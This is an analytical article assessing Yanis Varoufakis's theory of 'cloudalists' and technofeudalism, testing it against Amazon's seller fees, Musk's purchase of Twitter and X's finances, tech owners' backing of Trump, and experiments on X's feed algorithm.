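# Yanis Varoufakis on Elon Musk, Donald Trump and the tech owners he calls cloudalists

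## Who are the "cloudalists", and how do they differ from other capitalists?

Yanis Varoufakis is a Greek economist who was his country's finance minister from January to July 2015. He argues that the owners of large digital platforms, such as Amazon, Google and Meta, have become a new ruling class, which he calls the cloudalists. Since 2022 he has used the idea to explain Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the support that Musk and other technology owners gave Donald Trump, and parts of Trump's economic policy.

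Varoufakis has used the name since at least April 2022, when he gave an online lecture titled *Cloudalists* (2022). By November of that year he had applied the same vocabulary to Musk, in an article quoted by Freethought Blogs' *Yanis Varoufakis on Elon Musk’s place in the rise of technofeudalism* (2022). His 2023 book, *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism*, made the full case, and in August 2026 he defended it against Marxist critics in the long essay *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026). He sometimes writes "techlord" for cloudalist, and "broligarch" for those around Trump.

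Varoufakis distinguishes cloudalists from other capitalists by the kind of capital they own. Ordinary capital consists of things people make in order to produce other things, such as steam engines or industrial robots. On the page for his University of Athens course, *Cloud capital and the international political economy of Big Tech*, he calls this a "produced means of production" and cloud capital a "produced means of behavioural modification". Cloud capital consists of server farms, fibre-optic cables, cell towers, software and algorithms, which its owners use to change what people want and do.

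For Varoufakis, whether a machine is ordinary capital or cloud capital depends on how it is used. When Amazon rents out server space or Netflix sells a subscription, the machines are ordinary capital because a customer is paying for a product. The same servers become cloud capital when they run a page that recommends a bicycle to a shopper who pays nothing for the recommendation.

In *Musk, Trump and the Broligarchs’ novel hyper-weapon* (2025), written for Le Monde, he gives cloud capital five roles that he says no earlier capital could fill:

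- It captures people's attention.
- It creates desires in them.
- It sells them what they now want, directly and outside any traditional market.
- It directs and times employees in factories and warehouses, often through a device on the wrist.
- It draws unpaid work from users, whose reviews, ratings, videos and photos add to the platform's power.

Varoufakis grants in the 2026 essay that television advertisers were already doing something like the first two. He thinks the two-way exchange is new. A television advertisement is the same for every viewer, whereas an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa responds to one person, records the answer and adjusts.

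The rest of his vocabulary describes where people stand in relation to this capital. Users who do the unpaid work are cloud serfs. Conventional producers who need a platform to reach their buyers are vassal capitalists, and the cut that the platform's owner takes from them is cloud rent. The platform itself is a cloud fief, a place where the owner's algorithm matches buyers with sellers. Technofeudalism is the whole system, in which cloud fiefs replace markets and cloud rent replaces profit as the main source of power. (Techlordism, a later coinage, is the ideology that he says justifies it.)

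Varoufakis takes his sense of "rent" from David Ricardo and Karl Marx, for whom absolute rent was what a landowner charged for mere permission to use the land. Cory Doctorow (2023), in *Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig*, quotes the main contrast with profit: "Profit is vulnerable to market competition, rent is not." If a rival brings out a better espresso machine, the maker of the old one loses profit, but the landlord of the street where both have their shops still collects rent from whichever survives.

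### The espresso machine

Varoufakis describes such a purchase in his article *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (December 2025). A shopper whose espresso machine has broken types "espresso machines" into Amazon's search box. Amazon has already used years of the shopper's searches, purchases, clicks and reviews to recommend books, music and films, well enough that the shopper has come to trust the top results. The software now ranks several vendors, and the shopper, in a hurry, picks one of the first. Amazon collects up to 40% of the price when the shopper clicks. The maker accepts this because refusing would remove its machines from the top results for everyone likely to buy one.

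Varoufakis names no price, but if the machine costs $200, a 40% cut gives Amazon $80 and leaves the maker $120 to cover parts, wages and all other costs before it makes any profit. Because the cut is a percentage, Amazon also has a reason to steer shoppers to more expensive machines. Moving a shopper from a $150 machine to the $200 one raises its cut from $60 to $80. Varoufakis says the software guides people to the highest price they will pay, though he offers no evidence in the article that Amazon ranks espresso machines this way.

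Varoufakis compares Amazon with Gosplan, the Soviet Union's State Planning Committee, which matched supplies of steel, oil, food and clothes with those who needed them. Gosplan made the match first and then set a price to serve political aims, such as keeping basic goods affordable. He says Amazon also makes the match first, but then sets the price to maximise Jeff Bezos's cloud rent. (Varoufakis writes as if Bezos, Amazon's founder, owned the whole company, but other people own most of the shares.) Buyers on Amazon cannot talk to sellers or to one another unless the software allows it. He argues that Amazon is therefore not a market, because buyers can talk to sellers and to one another even under a monopoly.

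The comparison fits Amazon's search page better than it fits prices. *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*, by the research firm Marketplace Pulse, reports that independent sellers on Amazon set their own prices and that some raise them to cover higher fees. Yet Amazon appears to restrain those sellers through an algorithm that keeps them from charging less on other sites, which is described by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, or ILSR (2026), an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration. ILSR also reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for an emergency injunction in February 2026, pointing to evidence that Amazon had conspired with vendors to raise their prices elsewhere. If Bonta is right, Amazon has a great deal of market power. But cheaper offers on other sites threaten a company only if shoppers might go and find them, and Gosplan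 never faced that threat.

As a total, the 40% figure is probably too low. Marketplace Pulse worked from the accounts of a sample of sellers in early 2023 and found that Amazon was taking more than half of a typical seller's revenue, up from 40% five years before. Its breakdown looks like this for the $200 machine:

| Charge | Share of price | On $200 | Does Amazon require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
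| Referral fee | 15% | $30 | Yes |
| Storage, packing and delivery by Amazon | 20–35% | $40–70 | No |
| Advertising on Amazon | up to 15% | up to $30 | No |

A seller at the typical figure therefore keeps less than $100. Other estimates are similar. ILSR's *Amazon's Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* put the American share at 45% in the first half of that year, up from 19% in 2014. The US competition regulator, the FTC, sued Amazon in 2023 and put the share at close to half for the typical seller using its delivery service. Modern Retail (2026) still gives roughly half.

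Not all of this is rent, though. The maker would have to pay for storing and delivering the espresso machine wherever it was sold. Amazon points out that only the referral fee and a small selling-plan charge are compulsory, and that more than 60% of its American sellers ship some or all of their orders themselves. Without the delivery fee, the charges for access and visibility come to between $30 and $60 on the $200 machine, or 15% to 30%. That range may be too low, because Marketplace Pulse says sellers rarely succeed without Amazon's delivery service, so part of the delivery fee may also be a charge for visibility. In a separate case over Amazon's advertising auctions, the FTC alleges that the company covertly raised prices for more than a million brands and sellers for over seven years.

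The size of a cut also doesn't show that it is rent. By Amazon's own comparison, makers who sell through wholesalers keep only 38% to 75% of the sale price, and nobody calls wholesalers feudal lords, although they do buy the stock and carry the risk that it will not sell. The better test is whether the seller can refuse, and on that test the evidence mostly favours Varoufakis. *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers*, an April 2026 survey report from Marketplace Pulse, puts Amazon's share of American online retail at 36%. Among the sellers most frustrated with Amazon's fees, 24% were reducing its share of their business and 42% were increasing it. One seller quoted in the FTC's 2023 complaint said, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

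Sellers still have some power over Amazon. They account for 62% of the units sold on the site, and fewer than 8,000 of them make half of its American third-party sales. When some sellers organised an advertising boycott for April 15, 2026, Amazon postponed a change to its payment terms the day before the boycott was due. Marketplace Pulse thinks the company was more worried about how the dispute would look during the FTC's case than about the lost money.

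### Is this still capitalism?

Several reviewers on the left accept much of Varoufakis's description but reject the name. In *Rezension*, her review for the German magazine Surplus, the historian Andrea Komlosy (2026) finds the diagnosis strong but the term wrong, because there are data centres and profits behind the cloud.

Boris Kagarlitsky, a Russian Marxist, wrote the review *Yanis Varoufakis’s ‘Technofeudalism’* (2026) in a penal colony, where he is serving five years for opposing the war on Ukraine. He agrees with almost all of Varoufakis's account of how platforms grew after the 2008 crisis, but disagrees with him about feudalism. He argues that the so-called vassals are tenants who hand over part of their profits for a piece of virtual space, much as a shopkeeper pays the owner of a building. Medieval vassals owed military service and other duties, and brought in no money. Lords took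 crops and labour from peasants directly, and money rents spread when the bourgeois order was already replacing feudalism. If that history is right, an economy full of rents is a sign of capitalism.

Kagarlitsky also objects to comparing platform users to serfs. Russian peasants once had Yuriev Day, a period in the year when they could move to another estate, and serfdom triumphed only after they lost it. Platform users can still leave, and he notes that many have left Twitter. Nikos Smyrnaios (2026), in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, relays a related doubt about whether users are working at all, since a person who searches on Google wants information and the data Google gains is a by-product.

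These objections imply that Amazon is a capitalist firm collecting monopoly rents, as such firms have long done. Varoufakis concedes much of this in the 2026 essay. He says that history is not returning to feudalism, that capitalism has always contained rents, and that the big technology companies invest as ruthlessly as Ford and Edison did. But he maintains one difference, which is that Edison's and Ford's capital produced electricity, turbines and cars, while Bezos's cloud capital "produces nothing" except the power to enclose buyers and sellers and charge for access.

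Varoufakis replies that users' freedom to leave is only formal, because every post, rating and purchase makes leaving harder. This argument is persuasive for a trader whose reputation consists of ten years of ratings on one site, but much less so for a shopper who can buy an espresso machine somewhere else in five minutes.

The contrast with Ford also has problems, starting with the word "produces". Varoufakis uses it in Marx's sense, which counts only goods and services made for sale, so a free search result is not a product, however useful it is. By a related definition, he also classes gold miners' work as unproductive. In ordinary English, finding someone a suitable espresso machine and delivering it the next day is a service, so part of the gap between Bezos and Ford comes from the choice of definition.

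Varoufakis accepts a point from another critic, Evgeny Morozov, that Amazon's server-rental business earns most of Bezos's money by selling services to other companies. He replies that customers such as Uber, Airbnb and Meta use the servers to run cloud capital of their own, which makes the business a joint venture in cloud capital. This reply fails, because the same reasoning would make a firm that sells bricks to a landlord a landlord too. Varoufakis also mentions in his notes that Amazon's servers run the software of factory robots, which is ordinary production.

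The hardest problem is measurement. Henry Snow, reviewing the book in Jacobin, objected that Alexa has cost Amazon billions. Varoufakis calls the losses "an accounting mirage", because Alexa brings in cloud rents that accountants do not and cannot assign to it. That may be true, but it would mean that no set of accounts could be evidence against his claim. He concedes that profits and rents are hard to separate, and harder now that the same machines generate both. He writes that whether all this amounts to a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

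His readings of Musk and Trump need only the weaker claim that the owner of a platform has a power over other people that the owner of a car factory lacks and might pay a great deal to get. The Amazon evidence supports this claim fairly well for sellers and less well for users.

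## Why does Varoufakis say Musk bought Twitter, and did the purchase do what he expected?

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and Varoufakis explained it the next month in an article for Project Syndicate. He argued that Musk was the world's richest entrepreneur but did not belong to the new ruling class, and that Twitter might let him join it.

Varoufakis argues that Musk bought Twitter because he lacked an interface, a place where millions of people spend time and where an algorithm can learn and change what they want. Musk's car company, Tesla, gathered data from cars on the road and tied drivers to his systems. The satellites of his rocket company, SpaceX, helped other technology owners build up their cloud capital. But neither company gave him an interface, and while he was busy with cars and rockets, Amazon, Google, Alibaba, Facebook and Tencent (the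 Chinese owner of WeChat) had taken hold of the others. Varoufakis thinks Musk could not create one from scratch, and he writes that Twitter was the only one for sale.

When Musk bought Twitter, he talked about protecting it as a "public square". Varoufakis calls this a smart tactic, because it kept commentators arguing about free speech and Donald Trump's return to the site. He thinks Musk's real aim was to build an "everything app", as Musk said in a tweet. Varoufakis defines this as an app that lets its owner modify what consumers do, draw free labour from users and charge vendors cloud rent. To build it, Musk would have to clear out bots and trolls so that the company knew who its users were, and connect Twitter to the data from his cars and satellites.

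Varoufakis ends the article by asking whether Twitter will secure Musk's place in the new class. He sounded surer in an interview with Equal Times, a labour news site, which IHU (2025) republished in Portuguese that April. He called Musk "a latecomer to the cloud capital game" who had bought Twitter "for a song". Varoufakis said Musk was turning the site, renamed X in 2023, into an everything app "which connects Starlink to every Tesla car in the world". Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service.

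### Other explanations of the purchase

Varoufakis's article leaves out that Musk tried to back out of the deal. Musk signed a binding contract in April 2022, at $54.20 a share, and gave up the usual right to inspect the company's books first. In July, after technology shares had fallen, he announced that he was withdrawing and accused Twitter of understating its number of bots. Twitter sued to force him to complete the purchase, and he gave in on October 4, about two weeks before the trial was due to start.

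The contract best explains why the sale closed in October at the April price. Musk's attempt to back out also counts against Varoufakis's account, since a man who saw Twitter as his only way into the ruling class had little reason to walk away from it. But Musk may only have been bargaining for a lower price, and the contract can't explain why he made the offer.

Impulse may explain some of that. In the ten days between disclosing that he had become Twitter's largest shareholder and bidding for the company, Musk accepted a seat on its board and then turned it down. There is also good evidence that ideology motivated him. On the day of the bid he told a TED conference that he did not care about the economics and that civilisation needed a widely trusted public platform. As owner he restored accounts that Twitter had banned. In November 2023 he swore on stage at advertisers who had stopped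 spending, which an owner mainly interested in rent would not have done, because advertisers paid that rent.

Musk's interest in an everything app was real and predated the deal. In 1999 he co-founded an online bank called X.com, which became part of PayPal, and in June 2022 he praised WeChat to Twitter's staff. But he posted the tweet about the everything app on October 4, the day he gave in to the lawsuit, when he had good reason to present a purchase he could no longer avoid in a positive light. He added that Twitter would probably speed the project up by three to five years, which implies that he thought he could build it without Twitter. So Varoufakis has identified one of Musk's motives, but there is little evidence that it was the main one.

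### Is X an everything app yet?

Musk's AI company, xAI, took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. To sell shares to the public in June 2026, SpaceX had to publish accounts that cover X, which appear in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). More than three years after Musk bought Twitter, SpaceX still presented the everything app as something it aims to build, with payments, banking and commerce alongside posts and messages.

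The company has been slow to introduce payments. An American payments company needs a licence from each state where it operates, and Twitter had its first three by July 2023, according to Fortune (2023). SpaceX dates the first trial version of the service, called X Money, to November 2025. Musk planned to launch it in April 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that his record at X made him unfit to run a financial service, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Musk Ahead of X Money Launch* (2026). X Money launched in late July, and Washenko (2026) reported in *X Money begins limited US rollout* that only paying subscribers could join.

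X Money doesn't yet look like a source of cloud rent. Users can send each other money for free, according to Bakshi's *'X Money' launched for Premium X users across most US states* (2026). In late October the service was still available only to selected American users, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says X Plans $1 Payments Through a Long Press on Like* (2026). Musk gave no date for the $1 payments. For the part of the company that contains X, SpaceX lists revenue from advertising, subscriptions, data licences and paid access to its AI models, but not from a commission on vendors' sales.

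Nor does X seem to know who most of its users are. A subscription links an account to a means of payment, and a payments service has to check its customers' identities, but X had only 4.4 million paying subscribers in March 2026. That is less than 1% of the 550 million people who, by SpaceX's count, used X or its chatbot, Grok, each month. Social Media Today points out that X had been claiming 600 million, and mentions continuing worries that bots and political influence operations dominate the site. (Twitter used to count daily users, and had about 238 million in mid-2022, so the figures cannot show whether the audience has grown.)

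Varoufakis's expectation about data from cars and satellites is the hardest to check. X and Starlink now belong to one company, but Tesla was still separate at the flotation. SpaceX promotes two joint projects with Tesla: Terafab, a plan to make computer chips, and Macrohard, software meant to do office work by itself. Tesla also began putting Grok into its cars in 2025. None of this is the stream of driving and satellite data into X that Varoufakis described, though such a stream could exist without SpaceX publicizing it. SpaceX says X's encrypted chat service has no connection to advertising, so in that respect Musk has moved away from what Varoufakis expected.

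### What X earns

SpaceX reports X and xAI together as its AI segment. The segment's revenue for 2023 and 2024 is close to X's own, because SpaceX says substantially all of it came from X. From 2025 it includes a growing amount from Grok. Social Media Today puts X's advertising sales at $1.8 billion in 2025, and the figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from that number using the yearly changes SpaceX reports.

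| Year | Segment revenue | Advertising on X | Segment operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2.96 billion | about $2.3 billion | $3.97 billion |
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | about $1.7 billion | $1.56 billion |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.36 billion |

Twitter took in about $4.4 billion in 2022, roughly 90% of it from advertising, so Musk has lost more than half of the advertising business he bought. The 2023 loss includes write-downs of almost $3.8 billion, mostly for the Twitter brand, which Musk had scrapped. The much larger 2025 loss came mainly from spending on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising revenue fell by another $100 million from a year earlier, which SpaceX blames on a temporary disruption while it rebuilt its advertising system.

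These figures fit poorly with the idea that X collects rent. Unlike many of Amazon's sellers, X's advertisers could go elsewhere, and SpaceX attributes the fall of $595 million in 2024 to the loss of advertising partners. Subscriptions to X and Grok together brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024, but by Varoufakis's own rule a subscription is an ordinary sale rather than rent.

Musk has nevertheless kept the ambition that Varoufakis noticed in 2022. Varoufakis emphasised a letter in which Musk told advertisers that irrelevant ads are spam and relevant ones are content. He took it to mean that Musk valued only messages that change behaviour. SpaceX's prospectus still lists "making ads feel like content" as a central focus.

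X's current value is hard to determine. By August 2024 the fund manager Fidelity, which had helped pay for the purchase, had cut the value of its stake by almost four-fifths. Seven months later, when xAI took over X, Musk valued it at $45 billion including $12 billion of debt, almost exactly what he had paid. But he controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had agreed to that price.

X then became part of a much larger company, SpaceX. It planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each, and it sought a total value of $1.75 trillion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). In March 2026 SpaceX had borrowed $20 billion, partly to repay loans taken out by X and xAI, and agreed to repay that money from the share sale. New shareholders therefore helped to clear X's debts. The group's profits came from Starlink, which made $4.4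 billion in 2025 by selling internet connections, a conventional business in Varoufakis's terms.

### Data, AI and influence

X may be more useful to Musk as a source of data. SpaceX calls it a "data engine" for its AI business and says about 350 million posts a day help keep Grok's answers current. Public posts also help train Grok. The people who write them are cloud serfs in Varoufakis's sense, and this part of his 2022 account has held up best. He could hardly have foreseen this use of posts, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

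It is less clear how much the posts are worth. X also licenses data to other companies, and this revenue rose by about $90 million in each of 2024 and 2025, which is small compared with the segment's losses. A successful AI company also does not need its own social network. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has none, yet it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At that rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX as much in six weeks as advertisers paid X in all of 2025.

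Varoufakis had touched on a problem with this kind of income in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model that anyone could download. In response, he distinguished cloud capital from AI services, which he called a bubble. The distinction fits his contrast between profit and rent, since a company that sells answers can lose customers to a rival that gives similar answers away.

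SpaceX has bet overwhelmingly on AI services. It told investors that its products could compete for $28.5 trillion of spending, and it assigned $26.5 trillion of that to AI:

- $22.7 trillion for business software
- $2.4 trillion for computing infrastructure
- $760 billion for consumer subscriptions
- $600 billion for digital advertising

Only the advertising clearly belongs to cloud capital, and it makes up about 2% of the total. The total is a sales pitch rather than a forecast, since it counts everything customers might spend with any supplier, and SpaceX warns that it may be wrong. But it shows what Musk wants investors to focus on. If Varoufakis is right about AI services, Musk used Twitter to enter the new ruling class and then bet his company on a bubble. Otherwise, the largest opportunity in technology may lie outside cloud capital.

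Results since the flotation don't settle which it is. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue overtook Starlink's in the third quarter of 2026, and credits computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools. The AI segment took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That revenue is evidence against a bubble, but SpaceX invested more than twice as much in the segment during the same three months, and the analyst Craig Moffett argued that such spending needs customers outside the technology industry. At the full rate, Anthropic alone would account for about half of the quarter's revenue.

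Varoufakis could try to defend his account by arguing that AI services will turn into cloud capital. Grok is an ordinary service when a company pays for its answers. By his test, it would become cloud capital if it recommended an espresso machine to someone who paid nothing and SpaceX then charged the machine's maker. SpaceX says it might put advertising into the separate Grok app, and it expects AI to direct more shopping. This future seems plausible, but in June 2026 it was still only a plan.

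Financial accounts can't show whether the purchase gave Musk influence. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of its votes after the flotation, so Varoufakis's description of a single lord fits X much better than it fits Amazon. Varoufakis's own experience also shows how hard it can be for users to leave X. In the Equal Times interview he called the site a "cesspit" and said he wanted to leave, but he stayed because he had 1.2 million followers there and only 30,000 on Bluesky, a rival network.

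## What does he say the tech owners gained by backing Trump?

In a Le Monde article of January 2025, about two weeks before Trump returned to the White House, Varoufakis argued that the technology owners had bought their place beside Trump very cheaply. He began with a question that the British Labour politician Aneurin Bevan asked in 1952: how do the rich persuade the poor to use their votes to keep the rich in power? Varoufakis thinks the technology owners can do this better than any earlier rich class.

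By his account, they put a few hundred million dollars into Trump's campaign and gained hundreds of billions within minutes of his victory. He gives two figures for the share gains, 40% for Tesla and 23% for Palantir, a data-analysis company that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. He expected three gifts from the new government:

- very large contracts
- the removal of regulations on products such as driverless cars, drones and AI
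- state support in the owners' dealings with workers, suppliers and competitors

### The donations and the share gains

Varoufakis is about right on the total, but most of the money came from Musk, who spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mainly to help Trump. Thiel did not donate in that campaign, although two years earlier he had put $15 million behind the Senate run of JD Vance, who became Trump's vice-president. Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but only after he had won, apparently more to protect themselves than to seek a return.

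The Palantir figure is misleading. Palantir's shares rose 23% on election day, November 5, but that was before the votes were counted, and the company had published strong results the previous evening. The shares rose about 9% the day after the election. By the end of 2024 they were almost 50% above their election-day close, so Varoufakis could have made his point with a larger number.

The Tesla figure is accurate, though the rise took four trading days rather than minutes. The shares went from $251 on election day to $350 on November 11. Musk owned about 13% of the company, so he gained roughly $40 billion on paper, or about 140 times what he had spent on the elections. By March 10, 2025, the price had fallen to $222, below its election-day level.

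Even a lasting gain of this kind would not be cloud rent, because no seller pays Musk when Tesla's shares rise. The shares rise because other investors will pay more for a claim on Tesla's future income. Varoufakis could reply that land prices also rise when buyers expect higher rents, so a share price may include future cloud rents. That would be reasonable for Amazon or Meta, but Tesla earns most of its money by selling cars, and investors in November 2024 seem to have been hoping for easier approval of its driverless taxis.

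### Did the three gifts arrive?

The tech owners' companies did get government contracts. In April 2025 the US Space Force awarded SpaceX rocket launches worth $5.9 billion. That summer the Army agreed terms for buying up to $10 billion of software from Palantir over ten years, though the deal merged 75 existing contracts. Both companies had won plenty of government work under Joe Biden, so it is hard to say how much of this they owe to Trump.

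Deregulation has been less consistent. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from his budget bill. The same bill ended a $7,500 tax credit for electric car buyers, which hurt Tesla.

The government has also acted against a technology company, which is far from the free-for-all Varoufakis predicted. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that on February 27, 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after it refused to lift its limits on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June 2026, the podcast Varoufakis presents with the economics commentator Wolfgang Münchau, The Econoclasts, had included a complaint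 about "aggressive US nationalist regulations" in its notes to *NATO's narrative collapse & Anthropic's AI shutdown*.

Trump has helped the owners most by strengthening their bargaining power. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American platforms, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. He also fired a member of the US federal labour board, which left it without enough members to decide cases for most of 2025. This helped every large employer, including Amazon and SpaceX. But the FTC continued its lawsuit against Amazon, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate FTC case over Prime subscriptions.

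### Are cloudalists different from Rockefeller and Ford?

Varoufakis concedes that much of this is old. He mentions John D. Rockefeller, whose grandson became vice-president, and Goldman Sachs, which supplied Bill Clinton with a Treasury secretary who loosened the rules on Wall Street. He answers Bevan by arguing that such people bought influence over politicians or paid for ideas, whereas cloudalists own machines that change the public's behaviour directly.

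Varoufakis's own example of Henry Ford weakens the contrast between older industrialists and the tech owners. He says Ford bought a newspaper to bully city councils into ripping out their streetcars, but people usually tell that story about General Motors. Ford did own a newspaper, the Dearborn Independent, which he used mostly to spread antisemitism and made his car dealers distribute. So Ford also owned a means of changing minds, though he couldn't track each reader and tailor the paper to them.

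Two teams have run randomized experiments on X to test whether rearranging a feed changes political opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on one type of feed for about seven weeks. Some got the feed that X's algorithm selects, and others got a chronological feed of the accounts they already followed. X had no part in the study, and 4,965 people finished it.

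The algorithm changed the views of people who had been using the chronological feed. There were about 1,200 of them:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% |
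| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, or about an eighth of the typical spread between people. It seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change measurably.

Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The researchers think this is because people start following conservative activists while the algorithm is on and keep following them afterwards. They grant that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If they are right, the algorithm's influence lasts after a person turns it off, which supports Varoufakis's claim that users' freedom to leave a platform is only formal.

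The experiment can't show that Musk wanted this result. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear, compared with 3% for liberal ones, and it cut posts from news organisations by more than half. But Musk did not endorse Trump until a year later, and other researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he owned the company. An algorithm that promotes posts likely to get likes and replies may favour right-wing content even if nobody intended it.

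Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) comes closer to testing what a determined owner could do. The experiment, which *Science* published in revised form in 2025, involved 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 campaign. The researchers wrote a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democracy up or down in each person's feed for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer of these posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The team compares each shift to about three years of the long-run change in American attitudes.

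These effects are small and the estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. The more worrying finding is that about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how long people spent there, so an owner who did the same thing might not lose any users.

So the power Varoufakis describes exists, but neither team measured votes, which leaves open whether it exceeds the power earlier media owners had. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in 2000. Rupert Murdoch, who owned Fox News, is one of the people Varoufakis says would have given "an arm and a leg" for the cloudalists' power.

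### Techlordism

Varoufakis thinks the cloudalists also need an ideology, as bankers once did. In his telling, the bankers' need arose after 1971, when Richard Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and the United States began to run large deficits. Foreign exporters piled up dollars, which Wall Street channelled back into American bonds, shares and property. To do that, the banks wanted to be free of rules dating from the Depression. They found their argument in neoliberalism, which held that markets know best and that governments only make things worse when they try to correct a market's failures.

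In *NEOLIBERALISM IS DEAD. SAY HELLO TO TECHLORDISM*, published in April, Varoufakis (2025) argues that the new ideology replaces the free individual of liberal thought with a blend of human and AI, which he spells "HumAIn". It also replaces the market with the algorithm as the thing that nobody may question. In his account, Trump is "nothing more than a useful tool", because Trump's tax cuts and deregulation let cloud capital extract more rent.

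In a longer version, which the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) published in May, he says the ideology is meant to justify replacing people with machines in work such as driving, medicine and law, handing public data to private companies, and the technology companies' move into finance. On public data, he points to Palantir's ties with the Pentagon and to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led for Trump. If there is no clear line between a person and an AI, it is harder to object when a machine takes over a human decision.

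Thiel matters more than Musk in this part of Varoufakis's argument. Varoufakis called Musk "the least interesting and least influential of the tech lords" in Zeteo's *'The Great Lie of Liberal Democracy'*, and said that Thiel was more dangerous because he wanted capitalism without democracy. There is some basis for this, since Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He also admires *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predict that the very rich will escape state control and redesign governments.

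It is less clear that the cloudalists as a group believe in techlordism. Musk fits fairly well, since he founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers, but Varoufakis offers no comparable evidence about Bezos or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He also stretches Thiel's slogan that competition is for losers when he takes it, in his December 2025 article, to mean that winners should abolish the market itself. Thiel argued that a company should find a business without rivals so that it can keep its profits, which is much closer to the older defence of monopoly that Varoufakis contrasts with Thiel's view.

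Varoufakis nevertheless republished the argument in April 2026 as "Palantir and the New Order", and in June he and Münchau warned that Musk and Thiel see people as "primitive hardware", according to UnHerd's *The transhumanist future is closer than you think* (2026).

### Does Trump need the tech owners, or do they need him?

The December 2025 article adds another source of power, which doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. Governments have moved archives, health data and military software onto servers that belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Varoufakis says they now "lease back their own operational capacity" from these companies. A government that buys from another supplier may still depend on them, since Palantir's surveillance software runs on Amazon's cloud. Governments do depend on these companies, but by his own definitions this isn't cloud rent, because they are paying customers.

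The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff put this kind of dependence at the centre of a rival account, which they call Muskism. In the Verfassungsblog interview *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they argue that Musk has grown rich by attaching his companies to the state. They say he wants governments to be strong, as long as they have to rent their strength from him, and they call what he sells "sovereignty as a service". SpaceX carried out 95% of American orbital launches in 2025 and owns more than 70% of the satellites in orbit. Slobodian and Tarnoff see DOGE more as a way to join up government databases so that companies like Palantir could work across them than as an attempt to save money.

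Slobodian and Tarnoff also discuss X. They think Musk wants social media and AI to spread his values, because his way of doing business offers most people so little. But they give the rockets a bigger role than Varoufakis does, which fits SpaceX, whose profits come from Starlink. They could easily overstate how much Musk depends on public money, though. He said in June 2025 that NASA, the American space agency, would supply about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's expected $15.5 billion in revenue that year. The NASA figure excludes military work.

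That same week Musk and Trump fell out. Musk had just left DOGE, and he called Trump's budget bill an abomination. On June 5 he said Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' contracts and subsidies. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that NASA used to carry astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's value fell by about $150 billion in a day.

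Trump's threat against Musk fits poorly with the idea that Trump is the tech owners' tool, but the threat turned out to be weak. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cut, as Slobodian and Tarnoff would expect. Musk was also weak. He announced a new political party that month but soon dropped it. By November he was back at a White House dinner, and Trump had renominated Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA after withdrawing the nomination in May. In January 2026 Musk gave $10 million to support a Republican candidate for the Senate.

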